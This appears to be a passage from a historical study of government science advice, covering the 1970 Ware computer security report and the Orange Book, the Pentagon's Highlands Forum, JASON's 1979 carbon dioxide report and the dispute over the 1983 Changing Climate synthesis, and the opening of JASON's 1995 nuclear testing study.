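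Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, spent the summer and fall sounding out people from universities and industry. By October he had a steering group under Ware and two panels, one for policy and one for technology. The preface does not mention Ware's talk. The talk may help explain why he became chairman, but probably not why the Pentagon wanted a study.

The task force was more formal than JASON because it worked under the authority of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's official science committee. It also included government insiders, with five of the 11 steering group members working for the Pentagon or the CIA. The others came from RAND, Lockheed, Case Western Reserve University and System Development Corporation, a software contractor. Thomas Chittenden of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, rewrote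 the whole second draft.

### What the task force concluded

The task force mainly distinguished between closed and open environments. In a closed one, every user held a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines. Ware's group thought the technology of 1970 could keep secrets acceptably safe there. In an open one, some users had no clearance and worked at unguarded terminals over ordinary lines, and no existing technology could make such a system secure. The group advised against putting classified information on an open system unless its owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

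The risk also grew with what users could do. It was small if they could only run a few ready-made queries, but a user who could write any program had intimate control of the machine and could probe its defenses, for example by trying four-digit access codes until one opened a file. Programmers sometimes left "trap doors," hidden entry points that made later changes easier, and others could find them. Operating systems, the software that runs the machine, were already too large for anyone to test under every condition. The task force therefore held that software safeguards alone would never be enough.

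The task force put its policy advice in a covering memorandum to the Defense Science Board. Pentagon directives at the time prohibited shared computers of this kind, and the task force wanted the department to relax the ban so that contractors and military centers could gain experience with them. It also asked for interim standards, a research program, and a technical body to certify that systems were secure. It suggested that NSA might do the certifying, or that a contractor might run a new agency to do it. The group that had warned of the risk was therefore also asking for permission to take some of it, on the ground that nobody could learn to build secure systems otherwise.

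### Nine years under classification

According to its opening note, the 1970 edition of the Ware task force's report held "no information not available in a well stocked technical library." The Pentagon's stated reason for classifying it as Confidential, the lowest grade of secrecy, was that officials had taken part and readers would therefore see it as a guide to future policy.

Classifying the report worked against the task force's plan. Its members expected the computer industry to build the safer machines, and they wanted the report to reach other government agencies and industry research groups as well as defense contractors. Ware wrote in a foreword to the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1979), the edition that RAND reissued for the public, that the classification had limited the report largely to defense agencies and their contractors. RAND left out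 the covering memorandum when it reprinted the report in its own series, so even those readers did not get the advice to relax the ban and create a certifying body.

Ware's accounts of how long the report was classified differ slightly. In a note on its appearance on RAND's website, Ware (2000, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*) recalled that it had been classified for nine years, but his 1979 foreword dates its declassification to October 10, 1975. Nine years fits how long most readers had to wait, since RAND did not reissue the report for wider distribution until October 1979.

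Classifying the report withheld less from the public than the dates suggest, because Ware had already published much of the substance. The 1970 diagram of a computer's weak points closely resembles the one he had shown in Atlantic City, and he noted in 1979 that other ideas had "gradually seeped into the technical literature." Readers outside defense mainly missed an appendix that formally set out how a computer could enforce the military's complex rules on who may see what. They also missed the official endorsement, which was what the Pentagon had wanted to hide.

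Publishing the task force's report in 1970 would have given engineers a common reference earlier, but it is unlikely to have persuaded manufacturers to sell security that few customers were asking for. In *Security and Privacy in the 80s*, Ware (1980) recalled very slow progress into the 1970s outside a few defense installations. He wrote that commercial customers began to worry after fires, bombings and burst sprinklers damaged some computers, and he did not mention spies.

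### The Anderson report and the evaluation criteria

The Pentagon did adopt part of the advice. A directive in 1972 and a manual in 1973 gave the department a uniform policy on computers that processed classified information. Technical work moved to the Air Force, which hired the consultant James Anderson to plan a research program. His panel of ten included three veterans of Ware's task force: Anderson himself, Daniel Edwards of NSA, and Edward Glaser of Case Western Reserve, who chaired the panel. Two other members had helped the task force without belonging to it. These people could pass on the task force's ideas even where its report could not circulate.

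Anderson (1972) wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the Ware report "did not have the impact intended" and might have done harm by listing features that were necessary but not sufficient for a secure computer. A manufacturer could presumably supply every listed feature and still sell a vulnerable machine.

The panel concentrated on the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the system. Manufacturers had designed their machines to contain accidents, because they considered deliberate attack unrealistic in the commercial world. "Tiger teams," groups of experts who tried to break into computers as a test, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. But a failed attempt would have proved little, since the team might not have been good enough. Patching the holes that a team found also left the others open.

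Anderson's panel therefore wanted designers to start with a precise model of security and build it into the machine. A central mechanism would check every attempt by a program to reach data. It had to be impossible for programs to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to test thoroughly. The panel estimated that its plan might save the Air Force 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running computers that handled classified data, by removing the need to buy separate machines or clear every user to the highest level.

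The subject itself evidently did not require secrecy, since the Air Force approved this report for public release even though it described major flaws in a commercial operating system. The more general Ware report stayed Confidential for three more years.

The next steps were public too. In October 1979, the month RAND reissued the Ware report, *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979) set out a draft method for grading a computer's internal protections. Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, the nonprofit that later managed JASON, wrote it for a Pentagon program to encourage manufacturers to sell trusted computers widely. In 1981 the Pentagon set up a center at NSA to evaluate commercial products, eleven years after Ware's task force had said a certifying body was needed immediately. The center issued its criteria on August 15, 1983, and the Department of Defense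 (1985) reissued them as a departmental standard. Engineers called them the Orange Book, after the color of the cover.

The Orange Book had seven classes, from minimal protection up to A1, which required a mathematically verified design. Schaefer recalled in his retrospective, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, that the classes explicitly covered standalone computers. Although Ware's task force had worried most about machines that served users in many places, the standard that grew out of its work did not at first deal with networks. The Pentagon published a separate interpretation for networks in 1987.

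Steven Lipner, who sat on Anderson's panel for MITRE, noted in his history of the criteria, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), that ARPA was already paying for a prototype of a secure operating system during the Ware study. The Pentagon would probably have worked on the problem without the task force. The task force's clearest influence was the idea that an official body should certify computers, which it proposed in 1970 and the department slowly adopted in the following decade.

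### WarGames and the president's question

The film *WarGames* is said to have moved the government much faster. Released in June 1983, it shows a teenager dialing into a military computer and nearly starting a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's 2016 book *Dark Territory*, President Reagan watched it at Camp David on June 4 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for the security of government computers and communications.

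According to Kaplan, the film's screenwriters had asked Ware whether an outsider could get into a military computer. He told them it was plausible, because officers who wanted to work from home might leave a line open. Through the film, the president heard a point that Ware had been making in public for 16 years.

Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film raised the question for Reagan, but weaker evidence that it caused the directive. Fifteen months passed between the film and the directive, and by 1983 NSA's evaluation center had been running for two years. The Orange Book came out ten weeks after the film but had been in preparation since the 1970s, so the film did not prompt it. A president's interest could extend the reach of this work. The directive gave NSA a leading role in protecting civilian agencies' computers, including those holding information that was sensitive but not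 secret. That alarmed Congress, which in 1987 passed a law making a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for setting standards for unclassified federal computers.

### How the Highlands Forum began

By the 1990s the Pentagon was thinking about computer attack as a form of war. In 1994 a Navy captain, Richard O'Neill, had to write the defense secretary's strategy for conflict in an "information age." In *The Highlands Forum Process*, the transcript of a Harvard seminar, O'Neill (2001) said he couldn't write it inside the Pentagon because the people there told him what everyone already knew. So he went to see academics and executives, and in February 1995 about a dozen people met in Carmel Highlands, on the California coast. An assistant secretary of defense liked the result and asked him to make the meetings permanent.

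O'Neill named that assistant secretary and Andrew Marshall as the forum's two founders. Marshall headed the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's unit for long-range strategy. His office, DARPA and the assistant secretary's office supplied the first co-chairs. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the forum and renewed its support each year. After retiring from the Navy, O'Neill ran the forum with one colleague through his consulting firm, the Highlands Group.

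Meetings lasted two or three days and had 25 to 30 guests, at most a third of them officials. O'Neill filled the other seats with scientists, executives, journalists, film directors and science fiction writers. They received no fee and paid their own way.

One participant's account agrees with his. In March 2007 Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a longtime IBM executive, attended a meeting on "The Emerging Web" with about 25 experts. Linton Wells, a senior defense official, chaired it, and one session was titled "How Safe is it Going to Be?" Wladawsky-Berger (2007) described the meeting on his blog a few weeks later, so guests could evidently discuss meetings in public. He came away thinking that the Pentagon should lead research on the Web, as it had on the early Internet, and he acknowledged that industry would benefit greatly.

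### No reports and no names

O'Neill told the Harvard students that the law did not allow the forum to write reports or recommend anything as a group, and added, "we like it that way." He didn't name the law but probably meant the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The act does not forbid reports, but the forum would have risked its exemption from it by making collective recommendations.

The line between discussion and advice was hard to keep in practice. Wladawsky-Berger wrote that the 2007 meeting aimed to see whether guests could agree on a "Big Bet," a large change in technology that might affect the Pentagon within five to ten years. Agreeing on such a forecast goes some way toward advising the Pentagon what to do, even if it isn't a recommendation.

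The forum also had a rule against attributing remarks. When a student asked about it, O'Neill answered, "We do, and we break it." He posted presentations under the speaker's name on a website that about a thousand approved people could use. He left speakers' names out of the record of general discussion, and he occasionally removed a trade secret or let speakers reconsider their words. The resulting record was fuller than most closed meetings keep, but the public couldn't see it.

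The Defense Science Board, an official committee, worked on the same subject publicly. In 1996 it published an unclassified task force report on defense against information warfare (Defense Science Board 1996). In March 2001, a week before O'Neill spoke at Harvard, the board sent the Pentagon another task force's report, which found that the department could not defend itself against an information attack by a sophisticated state (Defense Science Board 2001). Outsiders can quote that finding and check what officials did about it, which they cannot do with a conversation at Highlands.

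### What the forum discussed, and what came of it

In its first two years, the forum looked to biology for ways to protect networks, such as computer defenses modeled on the immune system. Its summary of findings listed insiders as the most likely threat, the same danger around which Anderson's panel had built its whole 1972 study. At an early meeting in Santa Fe, the historian William McNeill talked about how technology had shifted power over thousands of years, and science fiction writers speculated about the next two thousand years. Guests then worked through three scenarios: states stayed dominant, transnational organizations won people's loyalty, or chaos spread.

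The forum also took up the protection of power, telephone and banking systems after President Clinton created a commission on the subject in 1996. O'Neill brought its members together with executives from Microsoft, AT&T and other companies for a crisis game designed at RAND. Players advise the president on an attack, learn that things have become much worse, and then go back to the day before to decide what the government should have done. O'Neill said the government never got enough of the companies that owned the networks to cooperate.

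At least one session dealt with the dangers of technology in general. In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could together threaten human survival. O'Neill was planning a meeting on very small devices that same month, and Joy called and asked to speak. O'Neill paired him with Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who worked on carbon nanotubes, and William Haseltine, the head of a genomics company. A later session considered what their discussion meant for defense research and for society. O'Neill reported no resulting decision.

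He did claim that the first three meetings had led to the Pentagon's policies and doctrine on information warfare, and even to the term itself. The claim about the term is wrong, because the Pentagon had already issued a directive called "Information Warfare" in December 1992. The claim about policy is more plausible, since O'Neill was the official writing the strategy and had convened the meetings to help him write it. If so, the advice reached policy because the official who hosted the advisers also wrote the policy.

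His other example was the 1999 Kosovo war, when the United States could have raided the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević's bank accounts electronically but did not. O'Neill attributed this to years of discussion, which the forum had helped start, about what counts as an act of war on a network. But government lawyers had their own reasons to hesitate, and O'Neill admitted he could not trace most meetings to an outcome. When a student suggested tracking results, he said doing so might be partly self-defeating.

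The risk of capture, in which advice is bent toward those who profit from it, is easier to document. O'Neill's firm had private as well as government clients. He told the students that the forum had recently brought Judy Estrin, the head of a new technology company called Packet Design, into the Pentagon. Her company had developed a defense against attacks that overload a network, and she met officials "before they lease this stuff." Officials could learn a lot from her, but she was also selling a product. O'Neill was also an unreliable judge of companies. He found Enron by comparing magazine rankings of successful and admired firms, and in April 2001 he praised it to the students as "a very good company." It collapsed in an accounting scandal that December.

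### Nafeez Ahmed's claims

Most of what circulates online about the forum comes from two long articles that the British journalist Nafeez Ahmed published in January 2015. *How the CIA made Google* (Ahmed, 2015) and its sequel described the forum as a hidden bridge between the Pentagon and industry that had shaped mass surveillance and the wars after September 2001.

Much of Ahmed's factual material is sound. He cited the Pentagon's 1997 annual report, which recorded that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had authorized the group. He also found emails from O'Neill among those that federal energy regulators released after Enron's collapse. On November 6, 2000, O'Neill, on behalf of an assistant secretary of defense, invited Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, to talk about transforming large organizations. The emails, as OpEdNews reprinted them in Ahmed's article, match what O'Neill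 told the Harvard seminar a few months later about Enron and about keeping officials in a minority.

Ahmed's inferences go much further. He wrote that the forum "fed directly" into the thinking behind the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but the Enron emails concern business methods. He placed the invitation to Lay within an account of Enron's donations to George W. Bush, though O'Neill sent it the day before the election, in the name of a Clinton administration official. He also wrongly called William Perry, the defense secretary when the forum began, a former CIA director. A general's attendance at a session is evidence that ideas reached the general, but not that the general adopted them, and Ahmed had no document linking a session to a decision on surveillance or the wars.

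Ahmed's account of a session on cyber deterrence, the attempt to prevent computer attacks by threatening a response, is partly supported by other sources. According to his second article, *Why Google made the NSA* (2015), Jeffrey Cooper, a vice president of the defense contractor SAIC, presented a paper on the subject to General Keith Alexander, the director of the NSA, at a 2010 Highlands session called "Cyber Commons, Engagement and Deterrence." The Monterey Institute of International Studies put the final version on its website in 2013. Ahmed also reported a formal agreement between the forum and the institute's cybersecurity program. A notice from the institute supports the connection, since it lists O'Neill as the forum's president at a 2014 roundtable alongside the program's director. No official record of the 2010 session has surfaced, so Alexander's response to the paper is unknown.

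The best official description of the Highlands format comes from Singapore's defense ministry, MINDEF, which held its own Island Forum in 2002, 2004 and 2006 and said it had "patterned" the event on Highlands. MINDEF's *Island Forum 2006* (2006) lists the 15 foreign guests, among them O'Neill, Microsoft's Ray Ozzie and the chairman of Disney's theme parks. They spent three days discussing defense research and industry with Singaporean officials. The 2004 meeting dealt with information operations. Unlike the Pentagon, Singapore announced its guest list in a press release.

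### The July 2025 suspension

Forums like these depend on officials being free to attend. In July 2025 the Pentagon pulled its speakers out of the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual conference in Colorado, the day before it opened. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the organizers' values "do not align with the values of the DoD," according to The Washington Times (2025). The Navy secretary and the commanders of American forces in the Pacific and in space had been due to speak. The agenda included cybersecurity and AI, according to Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025). The organizers said their invitations remained open.

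The following week the department suspended participation in all think tank and research events until further notice. SOFX's *Pentagon Suspends Participation in Think Tank and Research Events* (2025) reported that the order covered military officers, senior enlisted leaders and civilian staff. The public affairs, legal and policy offices would review each event for future invitations, and officials would have to submit their remarks in advance. The suspension would not obviously cover a meeting the Pentagon sponsored, as it had Highlands. But officials who need approval for prepared remarks can't easily join the unscripted conversation O'Neill had wanted.

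The order gave no end date, and it is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew it. It did not keep officials away from every outside event for long. In December 2025 Hegseth himself spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, which a private foundation runs.

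## JASON's 1979 report on carbon dioxide and climate

In April 1979, eleven members of JASON told the Energy Department that atmospheric carbon dioxide could double by about 2035 and warm the Earth by 2 to 3°C. Their report was unclassified, unlike JASON's nuclear study and the Ware report, so its lead author could take the subject to senators, lobbyists and newspapers. By July the National Academy of Sciences had a panel studying the same question, and in June 1980 Congress ordered a full study. The same law created a corporation to make fuel from coal, which the lead author had opposed.

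### A study that began without a sponsor

The work grew out of JASON members' own interest. In the spring of 1977 some of them held a two-day meeting at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado. A group led by the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald and the physicist Henry Abarbanel then took up the subject. Nobody sponsored this first study, according to *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* by Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), who are the son, son-in-law and daughter of the physicist William Nierenberg, a JASON member.

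By July 1977, MacDonald's group had written an unpublished paper, which Barbat (1979), in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, used to mark the point at which warming might bring drought to the United States. Carbon dioxide then became a topic of JASON's 1978 summer study, which the Energy Department sponsored. The department had just started its own carbon dioxide research program, which ran from 1978 to 1981 according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 70s*. JASON's report ends with a critique of the plan for that program, probably the part of most practical use to the department.

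Edward Frieman, a Princeton physicist and former JASON chair, could not have requested the study as head of the Energy Department's research office, because the Senate did not confirm him until December 11, 1979, eight months after the report came out (Monday, 2000, *Edward Allan Frieman Biography*). He took part in the early climate work, but as a JASON member. If he requested a JASON study as an official, it was more likely the August 1980 review of the department's program, *The Carbon Dioxide Problem* (Abarbanel, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1980).

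Concern about carbon dioxide predated the JASON report. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that tripling the gas would warm the Earth by 9°C, and a presidential science panel discussed the danger in 1965. MacDonald told the historian James Fleming that he had testified in 1966 that a doubling would bring about 3°C of warming (Fleming (1994), in *Interview of Gordon MacDonald*). In 1977 a National Academy panel under the oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote in its *Overview and Recommendations* that the trend in fossil fuel use might have to be reversed if further research confirmed the threat. The oceanographer Walter Munk, one of JASON's authors, had also worked on that study.

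### How the JASON model worked

The scientists first estimated how much carbon dioxide would be in the air. Emissions from fuel had grown by about 4.3 percent a year for three decades, and roughly half of the carbon stayed in the atmosphere. If both trends held, the concentration would double from 332 parts per million by 2035. Slower growth after 2000 would delay the doubling to between 2040 and 2060. MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979), in *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, thought the 4.3 percent growth rate was probably an upper limit. Most scientists assumed that the oceans absorbed the other half of the carbon, but nobody understood deep-ocean mixing well enough to be sure.

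Sunlight heats the Earth, which returns the energy to space as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of that radiation, so when its concentration rises, less infrared escapes and the surface warms until the outgoing energy again equals the incoming energy. Joseph Chamberlain calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2.8°C of warming for an atmosphere that absorbs all infrared wavelengths equally. John Vesecky divided the infrared into nine bands, because carbon dioxide absorbs some wavelengths far more than others, and got 3.8°C.

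Abarbanel's version, the JASON Climate Model, let temperature vary with latitude. Models of this type balance the energy separately at each latitude:

absorbed sunlight = A + BT + heat carried to other latitudes

T is the surface temperature, and A + BT is a straight-line approximation of the infrared that escapes to space. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the infrared escaping at any given temperature, so T must rise. Heat spreads from the equator toward the poles, much as it spreads from the hot end of a metal bar. Absorbed sunlight also depends on temperature, because snow and ice in cold places reflect light. When warming melts the ice, the darker surface absorbs more sunlight and warms further.

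The model gave an average warming of 2.4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with only 0.7°C at the equator and 10 to 12°C at the poles. It dealt poorly with clouds, which also reflect sunlight, and ignored differences between the northern and southern hemispheres. In a separate chapter, William Nierenberg tested how sensitive such models are to their constants. With A and B at their standard values, the ice ended at about latitude 69. When he raised both by 2 percent, the ice reached latitude 53, roughly that of Berlin, and when he lowered both by 2 percent, it disappeared.

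The main reason to believe the average figure was that a much more elaborate model produced a similar one. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald had used a computer to solve the equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and got an average warming of 2.9°C, with 8 to 20°C at high latitudes. MacDonald and his co-authors inferred that the balance of radiation controls the average warming, regardless of the details of the winds. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Manabe and Wetherald had also treated clouds very roughly, so both models could contain the same error.

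MacDonald's group expected warming of 2 to 3°C by the middle of the twenty-first century. They found the warming at the poles most ominous. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating shelves hold it in place. If warmer summers destroyed the shelves, the sheet might lose a third to a half of its volume in a century. Its complete melting would raise the sea by five meters. The group also thought warming might bring "Dust Bowl" conditions to parts of North America, Asia and Africa.

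The JASON scientists were much more cautious about remedies. Their overview calls for a large research effort and the "continued attention of policy-makers." In another passage, quoted in the Nierenberg family's history, they wrote that it was "not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions" against the buildup of carbon dioxide.

### Physicists outside their field

JASON had spent nearly twenty years giving officials quick answers on unfamiliar technical subjects, which gave it some influence in Washington. Its members also had less at stake than climate scientists, since their careers did not depend on climate research. Readers could also follow each step of a simple model, which nobody could do with a large computer simulation.

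Climate scientists were less impressed. They regarded the subject as their own and thought the JASON model too simple. One phrase for it was "little physics project," which the family's history takes from Finkbeiner's book on JASON. The JASON scientists more or less conceded the point, thanking more than a dozen specialists and admitting that each knew far more about the field than they did. The specialists included Charles David Keeling, whose measurements in Hawaii had tracked the rise in carbon dioxide since the 1950s. The JASON scientists also joked that, as physicists, they had welcomed the chance to show that biology did not matter, until three biologists convinced them otherwise.

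The study added little to what specialists already knew, apart from some ideas about the ocean. It was valuable because of who wrote it and what MacDonald did next.

### MacDonald and Pomerance in Washington

MacDonald had been arguing in public before the report was finished. On February 1, 1978, he appeared on the public television program *MacNeil/Lehrer Report* opposite the astronomer Robert Jastrow, who expected a new ice age. MacDonald answered that Jastrow had left out the effects of human activity, according to a transcript on the history site All Our Yesterdays (2023).

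MacDonald's most useful ally was Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist at the environmental group Friends of the Earth. MacDonald told Fleming that Pomerance had read a short paper of his and telephoned him. But according to the Pulitzer Center's *"Losing Earth" Full Text Summary*, a digest of Nathaniel Rich's 2018 magazine history, Pomerance came across the problem in a government publication on coal and then sought MacDonald out. Either way, the two spent days going over the science, and Pomerance then arranged for MacDonald to brief as many people in Washington as he could reach. They met with Carter administration officials, reporters and members of Congress, including Al Gore.

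MacDonald was a single JASON member lobbying alongside an environmental campaigner, so this was not JASON's work. But his standing as one of the group's scientists must have helped him get access to officials.

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, President Carter proposed an $88 billion program in July 1979 to make gas and liquid fuel from American coal. Turning coal into oil uses energy, which releases more carbon dioxide. By JASON's figures, coal released about 2.5 billion tons of carbon, ordinary oil 2 billion, and synthetic fuel 3 to 4 billion for the same amount of heat. MacDonald argued against the subsidies in *The Washington Post* and before a committee chaired by Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut. In August he wrote to Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, asking that the country try to understand the long-term consequences before spending the money.

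### The Charney report

The office of Frank Press, a geophysicist and Carter's science adviser, asked the National Academy for a second opinion on carbon dioxide. The document archive Climate Files also traces the request to Carter's executive office. According to the family's history, the request instead came from Ribicoff, who had read MacDonald's article and asked Handler for guidance. Ribicoff had already heard about the problem from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. The Academy may have received both requests, and MacDonald's campaign prompted at least one of them.

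The academy turned to Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He and eight other atmospheric and ocean scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from July 23 to 27, 1979. None of them had worked on the JASON report. Their task was to identify the assumptions behind the forecasts, judge how uncertain these were, and explain the result to policymakers. They left out energy use and the effects on society.

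Charney's panel examined the large computer simulations rather than rerunning JASON's model. It looked especially at Manabe's, which gave about 2°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a newer one by James Hansen of NASA, which gave about 4°C. Akio Arakawa, a modeler on the panel, proposed a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most likely figure. The National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) adopted that range. The panel had looked for a neglected physical effect that would cancel the warming and found none, although it thought the oceans might delay the warming by decades.

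Charney's panel of specialists therefore confirmed JASON's estimate of the average warming. The panel would have reached the same figures without JASON's calculation, but JASON had helped prompt the review.

In October the academy's Climate Research Board complained of "hurried and irregular procedures" and of readers who mistook the panel's views for the board's. Press's office requested a further study the same month, while admitting that it had not yet examined the first one.

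### A study and a subsidy

In June 1980 Carter signed the Energy Security Act. At Ribicoff's urging, Congress had used the act to give the academy three years to study how fossil fuels and the new synthetic fuels would affect the climate, and what the economic and social effects would be. The act also set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with a goal of two million barrels a day by 1992.

Congress did not make the subsidy depend on the answer, and the administration had little wish to let the question slow its energy plans. That April, Press had reacted angrily to a draft on carbon dioxide by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House environmental office. He thought raising alarm over hazards that were still speculative was a "disservice to the public." A deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that year about plans to triple coal use by 1995 and did not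 mention carbon dioxide.

An academy panel under the economist Thomas Schelling made a more respectable case for Press's view that spring. Its members acknowledged that carbon dioxide would raise very hard questions for every country, but wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." This forecast about research made delay seem low-risk. But Charney's group had pointed out that the oceans delay warming, so there was a real possibility that much of it would become unavoidable before anyone could measure it.

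### William Nierenberg's 1983 report

William Nierenberg led the academy committee that carried out the study Congress had ordered. He directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California and had co-written JASON's 1979 report. His committee published *Changing Climate*, a report of nearly 500 pages, in October 1983. It has separately signed chapters and a joint summary called the synthesis.

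Several of its estimates were milder than JASON's. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected carbon dioxide to double around 2070, while JASON had expected it by 2035, though they counted a doubling as 600 parts per million and JASON as 664. Revelle expected the sea to rise by about 70 centimeters in a century. A workshop he chaired had concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet was highly unlikely to disappear within 200 years. The committee recommended research but no early change in energy policy, and several chapters dealt with how farmers, water managers and coastal cities might adapt. Nierenberg wrote that the findings called for "concern, but not panic."

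Two days earlier, the EPA had published its own study, which forecast more than 5°C of warming by 2100. The Reagan administration called the study unnecessarily alarmist and pointed to *Changing Climate* as the sounder work. According to the Pulitzer Center's digest, reporters covered Nierenberg's reassuring remarks more than the book's contents, and Exxon and other companies lost interest in alternatives to fossil fuel.

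### The dispute over the synthesis

In a 2008 journal article, the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that Nierenberg had distorted the report. In their reading, scientists were by 1980 moving toward agreement that carbon dioxide required action. The committee's physical scientists shared this concern, but its economists, Schelling and Nordhaus, thought that people would adapt. The historians argued that Nierenberg, who was politically conservative, wrote the synthesis to follow the economists and play down the physical scientists' concern. His later career made this easier to believe, because in 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that went on to dispute the evidence for global warming. Jastrow, MacDonald's opponent on television, was another founder.

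Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2010. They had an obvious interest in the result, but they worked from the committee's minutes and letters, and these documents support them on several points. The academy's climate board chose William Nierenberg before Reagan won the 1980 election, so he was not Reagan's choice. Economists sat on the committee because Congress had asked about economic effects. One quotation that the historians used to show Nierenberg's indifference to carbon dioxide came from a memo about the difficulty of forecasting. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, drafted the synthesis, and Nierenberg edited it. The synthesis suggested that warming would probably fall in the lower part of the 1.5 to 4.5°C range because a panel on detecting climate change had said so, not because Nierenberg had inserted the idea himself.

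The family also had a strong point about the supposed consensus. JASON and Charney's panel agreed that serious warming was likely, but neither recommended cutting emissions. Even the EPA's report, with its far higher forecasts, concluded that a ban on coal was politically and economically out of reach. MacDonald had asked only that the government not subsidize a dirtier fuel. By 1983 the synthetic fuels program had largely collapsed, so the committee no longer had to answer him.

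The records do not show how much Nierenberg influenced the tone. His family could not find the draft sent to outside reviewers or the committee's response to their comments, so nobody can trace which criticisms changed the text. More than sixteen people reviewed the draft. Most liked it, one thought it should have done more to calm extreme fears, and one, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that it gave the impression of "let's cool it." Weinberg wanted a strong plea for nuclear power, but his description of the tone does not depend on that.

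Recollections conflict. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, wrote to Oreskes in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection. The same year Frieman, who had sat on Reagan's White House Science Council when *Changing Climate* came out, said of the report, "We knew it was garbage, so we just ignored it" (Oreskes and Conway, *Merchants of Doubt*, reprinted in Sceptic Watch's *Climate Science 1*, 2013). Perry was defending his own work, and Frieman's remark does not identify who "we" were. Perry's evidence is better on whether members formally agreed, since the minutes support him. But some of them may still have signed a summary they found too relaxed because their own chapters stood unaltered.

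The charge that Nierenberg overrode his colleagues is therefore unproven, and some of the evidence offered for it is wrong. It is harder to dismiss the milder charge that he and the committee gave a convenient report to an administration opposed to regulation, though the committee could have done so in good faith.

### What policy changed

There is better evidence that the government received and used this report than there is for almost any other JASON study. The Energy Department received it, officials heard its lead author in person, the academy checked the science, and Congress included a clause on the question in the 1980 act. Nicolas Nierenberg and his co-authors, who had no reason to exaggerate MacDonald's role, consider the JASON and Charney reports largely responsible for that clause.

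However, each of these acts produced another study. In October 1980, the National Commission on Air Quality brought experts to a Florida hotel to draft a climate policy. They argued for three days without agreeing on the first paragraph, and only the moderator signed the final statement. None of these reports led to an American limit on carbon dioxide in the 1980s. The coal-to-oil program failed, but more because oil became cheaper than because of concerns about the climate. MacDonald told Fleming that the Carter administration had put the energy shortage ahead of its environmental concerns.

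JASON probably sped up the review of the forecasts. The Energy Department already had a research program and the academy had a climate board, so somebody would have done one before long. Without MacDonald's campaign, though, the review might not have happened in the summer of 1979, while Congress was considering the coal subsidies.

In June 1980 JASON gave the Energy Department a second report, *The Long Term Impacts of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Levels* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1980). Its fourteen authors included Freeman Dyson and William Happer, who both later became prominent doubters of the dangers of warming. The most concrete decision came through personal acquaintance. Three agencies could not agree on which should pay for Keeling's measurements, and the record was at risk of ending. Nierenberg, whose institution employed Keeling, appealed to Frieman, his old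 JASON colleague, by then at the Energy Department. According to Monday, Frieman kept the money coming and made his department the government's lead agency for carbon dioxide research.

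## JASON's 1995 study of nuclear testing

In the summer of 1995, the Energy Department asked JASON whether the United States had to keep conducting small nuclear tests to be sure its weapons still worked. The Clinton administration was negotiating a worldwide ban on nuclear tests, and the Pentagon wanted an exception. JASON's panel, which included four veterans of the weapons laboratories, concluded that the country would learn very little from the smallest tests and that somewhat larger ones would help only if they continued indefinitely. Eight days after the date on the report, President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

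### What counted as a test

In 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear testing for nine months, allowed up to 15 more tests to deal with safety or reliability problems, and required a halt by September 30, 1996, if other countries had stopped too. In the spring of 1993 the Energy Department's staff asked the new secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15. She instead called a meeting and invited outsiders, including Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, and Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had belonged to JASON since 1960. Von Hippel recalled in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that he doubted the tests had a technical purpose. Drell favored them because he thought the Senate would not ratify a test ban unless the laboratory directors supported it.

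O'Leary was not convinced that the tests were necessary. Von Hippel remembered the director of Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories, telling her in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if they got as much money for not testing as for testing. Von Hippel considered this the origin of stockpile stewardship, a program of inspections, computer simulations and laboratory experiments meant to replace nuclear tests. Clinton extended the moratorium that July, and the White House soon set a minimum weapons budget of $3.6 billion a year.

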